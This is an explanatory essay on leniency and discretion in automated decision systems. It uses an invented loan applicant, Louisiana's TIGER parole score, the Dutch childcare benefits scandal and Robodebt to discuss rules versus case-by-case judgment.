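# Leniency and Second Chances in Automated Decision Systems

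## What would leniency mean in an automated decision?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or that produces the score or recommendation on which the decision is based. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort job applicants, and courts and parole boards to estimate who will reoffend. Much of the information these systems use is about the person's past. An adverse record is stored information that counts against someone, such as a conviction, a default on a debt or a broken rule. Leniency is any treatment milder than the system's ordinary result. The word covers measures as different as a law that hides old convictions and a bank manager's approval of a loan that the computer refused, and people who argue about leniency often mean different things by it.

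In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish several ways these systems get their criteria. Programmers may translate rules that officials have already written, as when an agency turns its benefit criteria into code. A model may learn to imitate human judgments, such as the grades teachers gave to past essays. Or a model may search past data for whatever best predicts an outcome the institution cares about. Credit scoring works by prediction, and it is a convenient example because US regulators and the scoring industry have described each step.

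### One application, step by step

Irene Dobbs, an invented applicant, stopped paying a credit card in March 2022, when she owed $3,100 on it. She had knowingly spent more than she could pay back. She cleared the debt in 2023 and has missed no payments since. In December 2026 she applies for a $9,000 loan to buy a used car.

The process starts with her **record**. US lenders usually send updates every month to the three main credit bureaus (Equifax, TransUnion and Experian), according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter in a manual for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator. A card company commonly passes an account to a collection agency after 180 days without payment. Both the original account and the collection may then appear on the credit report, according to *How Do Collections Affect Your Credit?* on myFICO, the consumer site of Fair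 Isaac, the company behind the FICO score. So Dobbs's one default may show up twice.

The **risk score** comes next. It is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, default or otherwise fail. Classic FICO scores run from 300 to 850, with higher scores meaning lower risk, and rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the next 24 months. Payment history makes up 35% of the score, according to myFICO's *What is Payment History?* Dobbs's score of 648 only gives his place in that ranking. To turn it into a probability, the lender has to consult an odds chart, which shows how borrowers with similar scores have behaved. Suppose the chart shows that 15 in 100 of them default.

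The **threshold** is the score at which the decision changes, and this lender's stands at 660. Nobody discovers a threshold in the data. Management chooses it, the FDIC explains, by weighing the revenue from more approvals against the cost of more bad loans. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $900 and a default loses it $6,000. If *p* is the probability of default, the expected gain on a loan is

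(1 − *p*) × 900 − *p* × 6,000,

which is positive only when *p* is below 900/6,900, or about 13%. At 15% the lender expects to lose $135 on each loan, and so it refuses, although 85 out of 100 people with Dobbs's score would have repaid.

The refusal is the **action**. (It could also have been an approval at a higher interest rate, since lenders use scores to set prices as well.)

The action also shapes the **new record**. Without the loan, Dobbs cannot add three years of punctual car payments to her file. If she goes to a lender that charges more, her monthly payments will be larger and she will be more likely to fall behind, and a late payment there would also reach the credit bureaus. *The Imperishable Record, Forgiveness, & the Future of Criminal Justice* (Fenwick, Jurcys and Porsdam-Mann, 2027) describes the same loop in policing and punishment, though it does not claim that every prediction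 fulfils itself. A high-risk label can bring closer surveillance, which produces more data, which seems to confirm the label.

### Five places where leniency can enter

In the ordinary case, the system gives Dobbs's default its full predictive weight, keeps the threshold at 660, and refuses her. Leniency is possible at each step of this process.

The record can **lapse**, meaning that it stops counting after a certain point. In the United States, a credit reporting company can generally report most negative information for seven years, according to *How long does negative information remain on my credit report?* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency. For a collection account, the seven years start at the original missed payment, so Dobbs's collection should drop off her report in March 2029, even if it is still predictive.

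Short of that, the record can lose weight with age. FICO scores consider the severity, recency and frequency of negative items, and in myFICO's *Ask FICO* (2017) the company's Tom Quinn explains that recent delinquency weighs heavily because it is very predictive of future risk. Calling this leniency is a little misleading, because if a four-year-old default predicts less than a four-month-old one, a score that discounts it is simply more accurate. The discount becomes lenient when the weight falls faster than the predictive value. Fenwick and colleagues' proposal could go that far. They argue that the weight of a criminal record should ordinarily shrink over time, and that an institution that keeps relying on an old one should have to justify doing so. They offer no general formula for how fast the weight should shrink, because offences and contexts differ.

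The lender can give applicants near the threshold the **benefit of the doubt**. It might lower the cut-off to 645 for people whose only adverse record is old, and accept the expected loss of $135 on applicants like Dobbs. Or it might keep the cut-off at 660 and have a member of staff review everyone who scores between 640 and 660. Some banks do give applicants in such a band an additional review by a person.

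A person can also **override** the system by making a decision that differs from its recommendation. This takes discretion, the authority to choose the outcome in an individual case. An override brings in information that the scoring system does not consider. For example, the loan officer may have read the permanent contract that Dobbs's employer has just given her. Overrides are not always lenient, since an officer can also use discretion to turn down someone the system would have approved.

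Finally, the lender can let the refusal stand and give Dobbs a **route back**. Machine learning researchers call this recourse, meaning the degree to which people can make changes that lead to a different decision. Dobbs can't change the date of her default, but she can keep paying her bills on time. According to myFICO, the longer she does this, the more her score can rise. A lender could tell her so and promise to look again in six months. Fenwick and colleagues propose a right to such a second look for people with criminal records, even where the information on file is accurate. The right would guarantee reconsideration but not a different outcome.

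### Mercy and its relatives

Approving Dobbs would be leniency whatever the lender's reason. Whether it would also be mercy depends on the reason, as small changes to her story show.

Suppose the default belonged to a different Irene Dobbs and a credit bureau put it in the wrong file. The bureau owes the applicant a correction, and a lender that approves her afterwards is not being lenient, because the default was never hers. The equivalent in criminal law is exoneration, which clears a person who did not do what the record shows.

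Or suppose she stopped paying because her husband had died and his wages stopped. Now the default is real, but she has an excuse, a circumstance that removes or reduces her blame. Many US states have written such excuses into insurance law. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that these states limit how far car insurers may consider "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child, even though a bereavement can strain a customer's finances and make a claim more likely.

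In the story as first told, Dobbs has no excuse. Mercy is leniency shown to someone who is responsible for what they did and whom others could rightly treat more harshly. Allais (2008), in *Forgiveness and Mercy*, describes it as leniency in inflicting a punishment that is due. A refused loan isn't obviously a punishment, because the lender may only be protecting its money, so calling an approval merciful is a somewhat looser use of the word than the philosophical one.

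Forgiveness, like mercy, leaves responsibility in place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness*, most philosophers hold that the forgiver still judges the wrongdoer culpable, with no good excuse, but no longer holds the wrong against them. They disagree about what this involves, particularly whether it is mainly a change in feelings or in conduct. An earlier version of the entry illustrates mercy with a boss who could fire an employee for an inappropriate joke but settles for a reprimand, though the joke never offended her. She shows mercy openly, from a position of authority, and without being the victim. Forgiveness can stay private, and on a common view only the victim can grant it. If that is right, the card company could forgive Dobbs, but the car lender could only go easy on her, since she has done it no wrong. Cancelling a debt, which bankers also call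 forgiveness, is a separate matter. Fenwick and colleagues use "forgiveness" more loosely, for institutions that stop identifying a person with an old deed, and add that a state need not feel anything to do this.

The difference between excuse and mercy affects what an applicant can demand. The philosopher Phillips-Garrett distinguishes excuses, which rest on what a person deserves, from forgiveness, which someone may grant out of compassion to a wrongdoer who doesn't deserve it. Mercy seems to be like forgiveness in this respect. If a lender treats the widowed Dobbs as reckless, she has grounds to complain because the lender has misjudged her. The Dobbs who overspent can ask for mercy, but she can't say that a lender who refuses it has misjudged her.

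A lender that has deleted every trace of Dobbs's default and then approves her has shown no mercy, because it no longer knows of anything to forgive. But an institution can also keep a record and stop acting on it, as credit reporting already does. A collection that the debtor has paid in full can stay on the report for seven years, but the newer FICO Score 9 and FICO Score 10 disregard it. So whether Dobbs's collection counts against her depends on which version of the score her lender uses, though the missed payments on the original card may count either way. Bureaus may also keep information on file after the seven years are up, and the CFPB lists cases in which they will still report it, including applications for more than $150,000 of credit. In 2030, Dobbs's default could therefore be visible to a mortgage lender but not to a car lender.

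### Rules, standards and two dangers

A rule is a norm whose content someone settles in advance, such as "refuse anyone with a default in the last five years". A standard is a norm whose content someone settles only when applying it, such as "refuse anyone who is not creditworthy". In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by this timing, not by how simple or detailed the norm is. A fixed scoring model with a threshold is therefore a rule, although it can look like a standard because it weighs dozens of facts about a person. The lender has settled what will count, and for how much, before anyone applies.

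Under the five-year rule, the lender would refuse her in December 2026 and accept her in April 2027, even if nothing but the date had changed. The December refusal is an example of **rigidity** if it is wrong for her case and nobody has the power to override it. Automation makes rigidity more likely because an institution has to set its criteria in advance, and the software can't take account of facts that nobody foresaw. For instance, the form may have no box for Dobbs's new contract.

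Under the standard, a loan officer could take the contract into account. Another officer might not, and then two applicants with the same history would get different answers. **Arbitrariness** means treating people differently without a relevant reason. In an example from BankersOnline, a trade site for bank staff, a loan officer overrides a refusal for a 37-year-old white man whom he knows, or feels he knows, but might not do the same for a 64-year-old Hispanic woman with an identical score.

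Reducing either danger can increase the other. A lender that finds its model too rigid may let its officers override it freely, which makes room for the favouritism in the BankersOnline example. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, listed "excessive overrides" as a form of inconsistent use. The FDIC later warned that a high volume of them is "equivalent to having no cut-off score". The OCC's remedy (1997) was for banks to set clear guidelines on who may override a score and under what circumstances. But a list of permitted circumstances is a rule too, and can also be too rigid. If it names only bereavement and redundancy, an officer who wants to help Dobbs has no permitted reason to override her score.

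A system with no overrides can also be arbitrary. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, following the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, point out that a criterion can be applied consistently without any good reason behind it, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. If a lender's model used an equally worthless criterion, it would apply to Dobbs every time she sought a loan there, and no officer would have the authority to override it.

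## What happens when an automated system leaves no room for leniency?

Irene Dobbs can take her application to another lender, but a prisoner who wants early release has only one parole board, and a parent who claims a childcare benefit has only one benefits office. If nobody there can change a result, the person has to live with it. Louisiana, the Netherlands and Australia have each run a system of this kind since 2010, and each did serious harm, for different reasons. Harm can come from wrong facts about a person, a rule that is too harsh, software that calculates badly, or the lack of any way to get a different result.

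### Louisiana's TIGER score

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair when Louisiana cancelled his parole hearing in 2024. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record, according to an investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and the local outlet Verite News. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him that a computerized scoring system had rated him a moderate risk of reoffending, so he was no longer eligible.

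The system is TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Its inputs include a person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Nearly all of these factors predate the current sentence. Alexander had broken parole decades earlier by drinking and staying out after curfew, and such violations weigh heavily in the score. The score doesn't count his classes or his clean record. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that some inputs also reproduce existing inequalities. For example, Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at similar rates, but police arrest Black people for it more often.

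The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built TIGER to decide who needed help. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer and one of its creators, said the idea was to flood the people at highest risk with counselling, therapy and job training. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a federal agency that funded the work, described a plan to serve 1,000 people at moderate to high risk. Inputs that prisoners can't change do little harm in a tool like that, since an old record may be a good guide to who needs drug treatment, but they do much more harm when the tool is used to bar release, because prisoners can do nothing to improve the result.

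TIGER was never only a treatment tool, though. By the time of LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), it was already guiding release decisions and had helped some people get out. Andrew Hundley, who was sentenced to life without parole at 15, won release in 2016 partly because of a low score calculated for his hearing. The sociologist Ed Shihadeh, TIGER's other creator, said that the previous 13-question tool had rated most prisoners as medium risk, so almost nobody got out.

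Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) changed the legal effect of the risk score. Previously, a low-risk rating was one of several conditions for parole by majority vote, and a prisoner without one could still win parole if the whole panel agreed. The new law requires both a unanimous vote and a low-risk rating in every case. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, although some of them would be ineligible for parole anyway.

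Alonzo Allen was paroled under the old law. He had the same rating as Alexander and a similar criminal history, with two parole revocations. At his hearing in 2021, his warden praised his work on his addictions and noted that he had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member asked Allen whether his rating might be wrong, and Allen said it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. When ProPublica wrote about him nearly four years later, he was sober, was driving a truck full time and had not violated his parole.

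Allen's success doesn't prove his rating was a mistake. If 40 in 100 people with a given score reoffend, 60 don't, and the score can't show who will. But the board could act on evidence about Allen that TIGER leaves out. LSU put the tool's accuracy at 80% or more, so even by that figure it misclassifies many people.

### Why lawmakers wanted the bar

Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, argued that hopeless applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved early release. Governor Jeff Landry called early release an insult to crime victims. McMath's argument is weak, since the parole board's caseload had already dropped by 40% between 2016 and 2023. Landry's is harder to answer with numbers because it concerns what a prison sentence should mean. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole adds in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the reforms reflect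 the will of the state's citizens, and that more than 55% of prisoners now have violent convictions, up from about 43% in 2012.

Paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect in August 2024. Most of the fall came before the new bar applied to anyone. The board granted 71 paroles in all of 2024, so even if it had granted none after July, it would have averaged only about ten a month in the first seven months. The board itself is a likelier cause than the score. Landry, who took office in January 2024, appointed five of its seven members.

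Later figures also support this. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the board had paroled 185 people in Landry's first two years, down from 858 in the two years before, while hearings fell from 1,785 to 714. If the board had kept approving about half of the people it heard, it would have paroled about 340. The score can't explain the difference, because those prisoners did get hearings.

Other parts of the 2024 law also made hearings rarer. Prisoners now need three years without a major disciplinary offence instead of one, and many wait five years after a refusal before they can try again. The most direct measure of the score's own effect is the number of hearings cancelled because of it, which was at least 70 between August 1 and December 13, 2024. At that year's approval rate of about one in five, those hearings might have freed 15 people. The true effect is larger because this count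 leaves out everyone who never got a hearing date, but it is probably a modest part of the total fall.

Louisiana's fixed bar made parole more predictable only for the people it excluded. For those who get a hearing, the outcome is still quite arbitrary. The board assigns members to panels at random, and two of Landry's appointees have voted for parole in only about 21% of cases, while the chair has done so nearly twice as often. Parole requires a unanimous vote, so one member can block it. Tyrone Charles, 30 years into a sentence for armed robbery, was denied parole in 2025 by the single vote of Steve Prator, who had been police chief when the department's detectives investigated the robbery.

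### Is there a way out?

Under the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *Parole Decisions* (2024), a prisoner who fails the disciplinary requirement by breaking a major rule can write to the board after 36 clean months and ask it to reconsider. The board also promises "meaningful consideration" to every eligible inmate and lists the risk assessment as one of eight factors. Neither provision helps someone whose score makes them ineligible, because the board has no say over eligibility. Their remaining route is commutation, a shortening of the sentence, which takes four favourable votes from the Board of Pardons and then the governor's approval. The board expects more people to seek commutation.

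Several legal scholars told ProPublica that the law may breach the US Constitution's ban on increasing a punishment retroactively, since prisoners like Alexander were sentenced when parole was possible. The low-risk condition remains in the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, and a 2026 act that amended the parole rules for juvenile offenders kept it, according to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026). Lawmakers abolished parole for most offences committed since August 1, 2024, so the condition does not apply to them.

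The rule failed because it turned an estimate about a group into a condition that no individual could meet through their own effort, and almost nobody had the power to make an exception. Nothing suggests that Alexander's file was wrong or that the software miscalculated.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents an income-based share of their childcare costs in advance, and parents pay the rest. The benefits service of the Dutch tax administration checks claims afterwards. For most of the 2010s, if a parent couldn't show that she had paid her full share, the service set her entitlement for the year at zero and demanded all the money back.

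A parent whose childcare costs €12,000 a year receives €10,000 in benefit and should pay €2,000 herself, but she can prove only €1,500 of her share. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owes the full €10,000. A proportional rule would count the €11,500 of costs she can prove. Because the benefit covers ten-twelfths of costs, she would be entitled to about €9,583 and would owe €417. She therefore owes 24 times as much under the all-or-nothing rule.

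The service also used a self-learning risk-classification model to score applications and send the riskiest to staff for checking. The Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated the service in 2020, found that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk, and ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff who reviewed these applications were not told why the score was high. The model affected who had to produce receipts, not how much they owed, but the recovery rule then made any gap in the receipts ruinous. Two parents with the same missing receipt could end the year €10,000 apart because the model had selected only one of them for checking.

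The service sometimes suspected whole groups of parents. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised it for stopping the benefits of 232 families connected to one childminding agency without establishing what each family had done. Parents whom the service accused of intent or gross negligence also could not get a standard payment plan.

A parliamentary inquiry committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The committee blamed all branches of the state. Parliament and ministers had passed strict legislation with no hardship clause, a provision that allows officials to depart from a rule when its effect would be disproportionately harsh. The service had applied the law without regard to individual circumstances, and the administrative courts had upheld that practice for years.

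The harshness came partly from the missing clause and partly from a strict reading of the law that officials and judges could have dropped much earlier. On October 23, 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, abandoned that reading. It held that the service could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had actually paid, and that it had to weigh the parent's interests when deciding how much to recover. The court based this ruling on the same legislation, before any hardship clause existed. In a 2021 review of its own case law, it accepted that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

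Parliament added a hardship clause in 2020. The clause is still needed under a proportional rule, since a parent may owe a correctly calculated sum that she has no hope of paying. Compensating the victims brought the opposite difficulty. Case-by-case assessment was so slow that the government promised a flat €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, with a separate procedure for those who had lost more.

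### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits, worked out entitlements from what a person earned each fortnight. The scheme compared the earnings in Centrelink's records with the tax office's yearly totals. If they differed and the recipient supplied no better information, it spread the yearly total evenly over the period of work on the tax record, often the full 26 fortnights.

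Suppose a student has no job for the first half of the year and properly receives A$550 a fortnight. He then finds work at $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. He earns $26,000 over the year, which averages out at $1,000 a fortnight. To keep the sum simple, say that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. At $1,000 a fortnight, he should have received $425 less than he did:

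(1,000 − 150) × 0.50 = 425.

Over the 13 fortnights of his claim, averaging produces a debt of $5,525, although he owes nothing because he earned nothing in those fortnights. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes, and people who claim unemployment benefits often move in and out of work.

The scheme also shifted the burden of proof to recipients. Officers had previously investigated such mismatches themselves and could require payroll records from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't reply, the system used the averaged figure. Many had moved house and never saw the letter, or had worked for businesses that no longer existed.

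In November 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken towards an alleged debt. The Federal Court declared that averaged income was not a sufficient basis for the demand. Justice Bernard Murphy of the same court approved a class action settlement in 2021, and found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million of it.

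In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging in this way did not comply with the legislation, but the ministers who approved the proposal in cabinet did not get that advice. The commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It recommended, among other things, a clear path of review for anyone affected by an automated decision and independent scrutiny of the rules and algorithms behind it.

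This failure differs from Louisiana's, where the legislature deliberately wrote the harsh result into a statute. No Australian statute made the student a debtor. The software worked as its designers intended, but the method they chose for establishing a fact was unlawful.

### Leniency or a correct sum

If each system had employed an official with the power to make exceptions, the one in Louisiana could have given Alexander his hearing. No one there had the discretion to do so. The board might still have refused him, and whether people use such powers fairly is a separate question.

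The Dutch parents needed different things. The mother with the €500 gap needed the proportional calculation and was entitled to it. A parent who had misread a form and received €10,000 for childcare that never took place would owe all of it under either method, but a hardship clause could help her by cancelling part of the debt or giving her years to pay. The families suspected because of their nationality or their childminder needed the service to look for evidence about each family before stopping its payments.

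The Australian student is like the Dobbs whose credit file contained a stranger's default. Waiving his debt as a kindness would wrongly treat him as someone who had been overpaid. Some people affected by Robodebt had under-reported their income, and leniency might have been right for them, but nobody could tell who they were until Centrelink had calculated the debts properly.

Granting exceptions can keep a bad calculation in use. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals set aside individual debts based on averaged incomes. The government did not appeal, so no higher court had to rule on the method. In 2019 a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and Centrelink recalculated it as zero before the judges could rule on averaging. Centrelink kept averaging other people's incomes until November.

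## When should a decision follow a fixed rule, and when should it turn on the case?

What happened in Louisiana, the Netherlands and Australia doesn't necessarily mean that someone should always look at the individual case. Tribunal members in Australia did look at individual cases, and the averaging went on for two more years. Dobbs might do well with an officer who studies her file and badly with the next one. Most arguments about when to follow a rule and when to judge the case are older than computers, and automation has mainly changed the trade-offs between the two.

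### Why general rules go wrong

In the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes equity as a correction of law where the law falls short because it is general. Lawmakers have to speak in general terms, but on some subjects no general statement is always right, so they legislate for the usual case, knowing they will sometimes get an unusual one wrong. Aristotle doesn't think this makes the law bad. When a case falls under the law's words but the lawmaker didn't foresee it, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been there and known the facts. Aristotle compares equity to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

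Equity in this sense is different from mercy. Suppose Dobbs missed her payments because she spent four months in a coma, with plenty of money in the bank. A lender that refuses everyone with a recent default is trying to avoid people who can't or won't pay, and she is neither. Approving her serves the rule's purpose better than applying the rule would. But if Dobbs had overspent, she would be the kind of person the lender had in mind, and anyone who wanted to help her would need another reason. Aristotle offers something like one in the *Rhetoric*, where he counts it as equitable to pardon human weakness and to consider what a person has always or usually been like, not only what they are like now. A lender who took that seriously would weigh one bad year against the rest of her credit history.

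In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains that every rule has a justification, which the rule replaces with something easier to check. In a version of his example, a restaurant owner who wants customers to eat in peace bans dogs. The ban covers too much, because it keeps out a guide dog that would have slept under the table, and too little, because it does nothing about a man shouting into his phone. Better drafting can reduce both errors, but any rule short enough to be useful will have some of each.

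The same happens with the five-year rule on defaults. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and 200 of them have defaulted in the last five years. Of those 200, 30 (15%) would default again. Of the other 800, 40 (5%) would default. A lender that follows the rule turns away 170 people who would have repaid and lends to 40 who won't. It accepts more people who will default than it rejects, but the rule is still sensible because the people it excludes are three times as likely to default.

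An officer could avoid some of these mistakes by asking whether each applicant will repay, and ignoring the rule whenever the answer is yes. Schauer replies that she would then no longer be following a rule, because she would be applying its justification directly. A rule affects a decision only when it requires a different one from the one the decision-maker would have made without it. Defenders of rules therefore have to explain why anyone would want an official to make a decision that seems wrong to her.

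### The case for rules

One reason to use a fixed rule is that it gives people notice. If Dobbs knows that the lender counts defaults for five years, she can wait until April 2027 to apply and avoid a refusal. She can't plan around a standard such as "refuse anyone who is not creditworthy". Friedrich Hayek made this central to the rule of law in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), arguing that a government should bind itself by rules it announces beforehand, so that people can foresee how it will use its powers.

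Rules also make it harder to treat similar people differently. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe how much human judgment varies for no good reason, and Tasioulas sets out their categories in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*. The same judge may decide differently after his football team loses. Some judges are consistently harsher than their colleagues, which is the problem with Louisiana's randomly assigned parole panels. People whom officials tend to dislike have the most to fear from discretion. The loan officer who makes exceptions only for customers he feels he knows can't favor them if he has no power to make exceptions.

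Speed can also favor a fixed rule. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. A careful individual judgment in eight years may be worth less than a rough one this month. The Dutch government turned to flat-rate compensation for the same reason.

Immanuel Kant went further and wanted to keep equity out of the courts altogether, calling it "a mute divinity that must not be heard". His example was a servant paid at the end of the year in money that had lost much of its value. Kant thought the servant had a fair complaint, but the contract did not cover inflation, and a judge cannot enforce terms that nobody set. That seems too strict for a benefits office, where the state writes the terms without negotiating them with the claimant. A milder version of the argument remains popular. Bernstein (2025), writing about the US Supreme Court, argues that explicit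 rules would protect individual rights more consistently than malleable standards.

### Kaplow's arithmetic

Kaplow treated part of this dispute as a comparison of costs. Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content before any case arises. Standards cost more to use, both for people trying to learn what the law requires and for the officials who apply it. The better choice therefore depends heavily on how many cases there will be.

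Suppose a rule costs 100,000 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 10,000 to write and 10 per case. With *n* cases, the two cost the same when

100,000 + *n* = 10,000 + 10*n*,

which gives *n* = 10,000. Above that number the rule is cheaper. Now suppose a machine can apply the standard for 2 per case. The costs are equal when 100,000 + *n* = 10,000 + 2*n*, so the crossing point moves to 90,000.

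| Cases | Rule | Standard, applied by people | Standard, applied by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 105,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 110,000 | 110,000 | 30,000 |
| 50,000 | 150,000 | 510,000 | 110,000 |
| 90,000 | 190,000 | 910,000 | 190,000 |
| 200,000 | 300,000 | 2,010,000 | 410,000 |

An agency with 50,000 cases a year would once have been foolish to judge each case under a standard instead of applying a fixed rule, but an automated system now makes the standard the better choice.

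These sums leave out the cost of mistakes. Suppose the rule gives the wrong result in 5% of cases and the standard in 3%, whoever applies them, and each mistake costs 50. That adds 2.50 per case to the rule and 1.50 to the standard. With human officials, the crossing point only rises from 10,000 cases to 11,250. With the machine, both options now cost 3.50 per case, and because the standard is cheaper to write, it is cheaper overall at any number of cases. So a small difference in accuracy that hardly affects the choice with human officials can decide it when a machine makes judgment cheap.

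An agency will give up a fixed rule for case-by-case decisions only if it counts the cost of its mistakes, and most of that cost falls on other people. The Dutch benefits service lost nothing by demanding far too much from parents. An agency that looks only at its own budget will treat such errors as free and keep using the rule even at 200,000 cases.

### What automation does to the choice

Scholars disagree about whether automation moves decisions towards fixed rules or towards case-by-case judgment. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argued that it moves them towards rules. (Due process is the US constitutional guarantee of notice and a hearing when the government takes away something important, such as a benefit.) Software fixes the outcome for a given set of facts in advance, so an agency that automates a policy ends up governing by rules, whether it meant to or not. Citron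 worried that agencies would choose between rules and judgment based on cost and convenience instead of the quality of the results. In Massachusetts, IT specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. In Colorado, programmers changed the rules while translating them into code, and people who applied for food stamps were asked whether they were beggars.

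Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* takes the opposite view. The main weakness of a standard is that people can't tell in advance how officials will apply it, and better search and prediction reduce that uncertainty. In the 1990s, for example, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and required drivers to go at a "reasonable and prudent" speed. The state's supreme court held in 1998 that this was too vague to enforce. Drivers would have had much less reason to object if a program could have predicted what speed a court would accept for the road and weather.

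Citron was describing software that could process a form but couldn't read a letter from Dobbs's employer. Language models can read one, so the machine-applied standard in the table is no longer far-fetched, though a model might not apply it well. Her claim that automation always means rules now looks too strong, but her claim that cost can decide the choice between rules and standards has held up better.

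Casey and Niblett (2017), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, think the choice between rules and standards will disappear. Lawmakers will state a goal, and machines will translate it into "a vast catalog of simple commands for all possible scenarios". They call these commands micro-directives. A driver's dashboard might show a speed limit that changes with the weather and traffic. Such a command would be as clear as a rule and as closely fitted to the case as a standard.

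The goal of an automated decision can be hard to state precisely. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, points out that a learning algorithm needs an aim that someone can specify mathematically. He counts this as an advantage, since it may force legislatures to be clearer about what they want. Specifying the aim is easy enough for a car loan. But parole has to serve public safety, the victims and the prisoner's own reform at once, and Louisiana's politicians cannot agree on how to weigh them. A micro-directive for parole would need exact weights, and choosing them is most of the moral problem. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, asks the more basic question of whether perfect law, perfectly obeyed, is a proper ideal for fallible people who have to live together.

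### Which decisions to automate

Citron would automate decisions where consistency matters more than discretion, or where human bias is a bigger danger than automation bias, the tendency to trust whatever the computer produces. She would not automate a policy that lets people plead extenuating circumstances, because programmers can't anticipate them all. Two other signs that a person should decide are a law saying an official "may" do something and a vague term that makes officials weigh conflicting values. By this test, a lender could leave Dobbs's score to software, but if its policy allows applicants to explain an old default, a person should hear the explanation.

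Citron partly accepts the objection that discretion only replaces the programmer's mistakes with the official's prejudices. Errors in code, she writes, will probably help some people and hurt others, while a prejudiced official harms the same group again and again. That was a fair description of programs whose rules were all written by hand, but it doesn't fit the Dutch risk model, which treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk and so repeatedly harmed the same group. Her remedy for prejudice is to make officials record their reasons and the weight they gave each factor. Such a record would help with models too, if it could be produced for them.

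### Bending the law to fit the machine

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019), in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, doubt that the law will stay the same as the technology changes. They distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, from "codified justice", which favours standardisation. They predict that AI will both encourage a move towards codified justice and benefit from it, because efficient and apparently impartial decisions will change what people want from courts. California's definition of murder, for instance, includes killings that show "an abandoned and malignant heart". If machines handled every other element of the crime quickly and well, arguments about this one would start to seem a nuisance, and a legislature might replace the phrase with something measurable.

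Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, shows that this can happen without any change to the text. US negligence law asks whether a person acted as a reasonably prudent person would have. Some lawyers read this as a comparison with average conduct. Others ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability, and others appeal to community conventions or morality. Average conduct is a fringe reading, but it is easy to compute, so people who want to automate the test have a reason to prefer it. If most drivers check their phones at red lights, a court that had adopted this reading would have trouble calling a driver careless for doing so.

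Sheppard expects the pressure to ease as technology improves and the mainstream readings become practical to apply. Something similar has already happened with the word "creditworthy." A banker who called Dobbs creditworthy might once have meant that she was honest, or solvent, or deserved a chance. A lender with a scoring model and a threshold means that she is less than 13% likely to default. That reading is defensible, but nobody had to argue for it over the others.

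Sheppard argues that replacing jurors with machines would remove a way for ordinary people to take part in government, a loss that remains however good the machines get. Pasquale (2019), in *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, raises a related objection to replacing officials and lawyers. He imagines a red-light camera that issues a fine nobody can appeal and takes it straight from the driver's bank account. No official's bias affects the result, but human responsibility has only moved to the people who wrote the code. Pasquale wants an identifiable person to give the reasons in ordinary language and answer for them. He accepts a chatbot issuing fishing licences, so his objection grows with the stakes.

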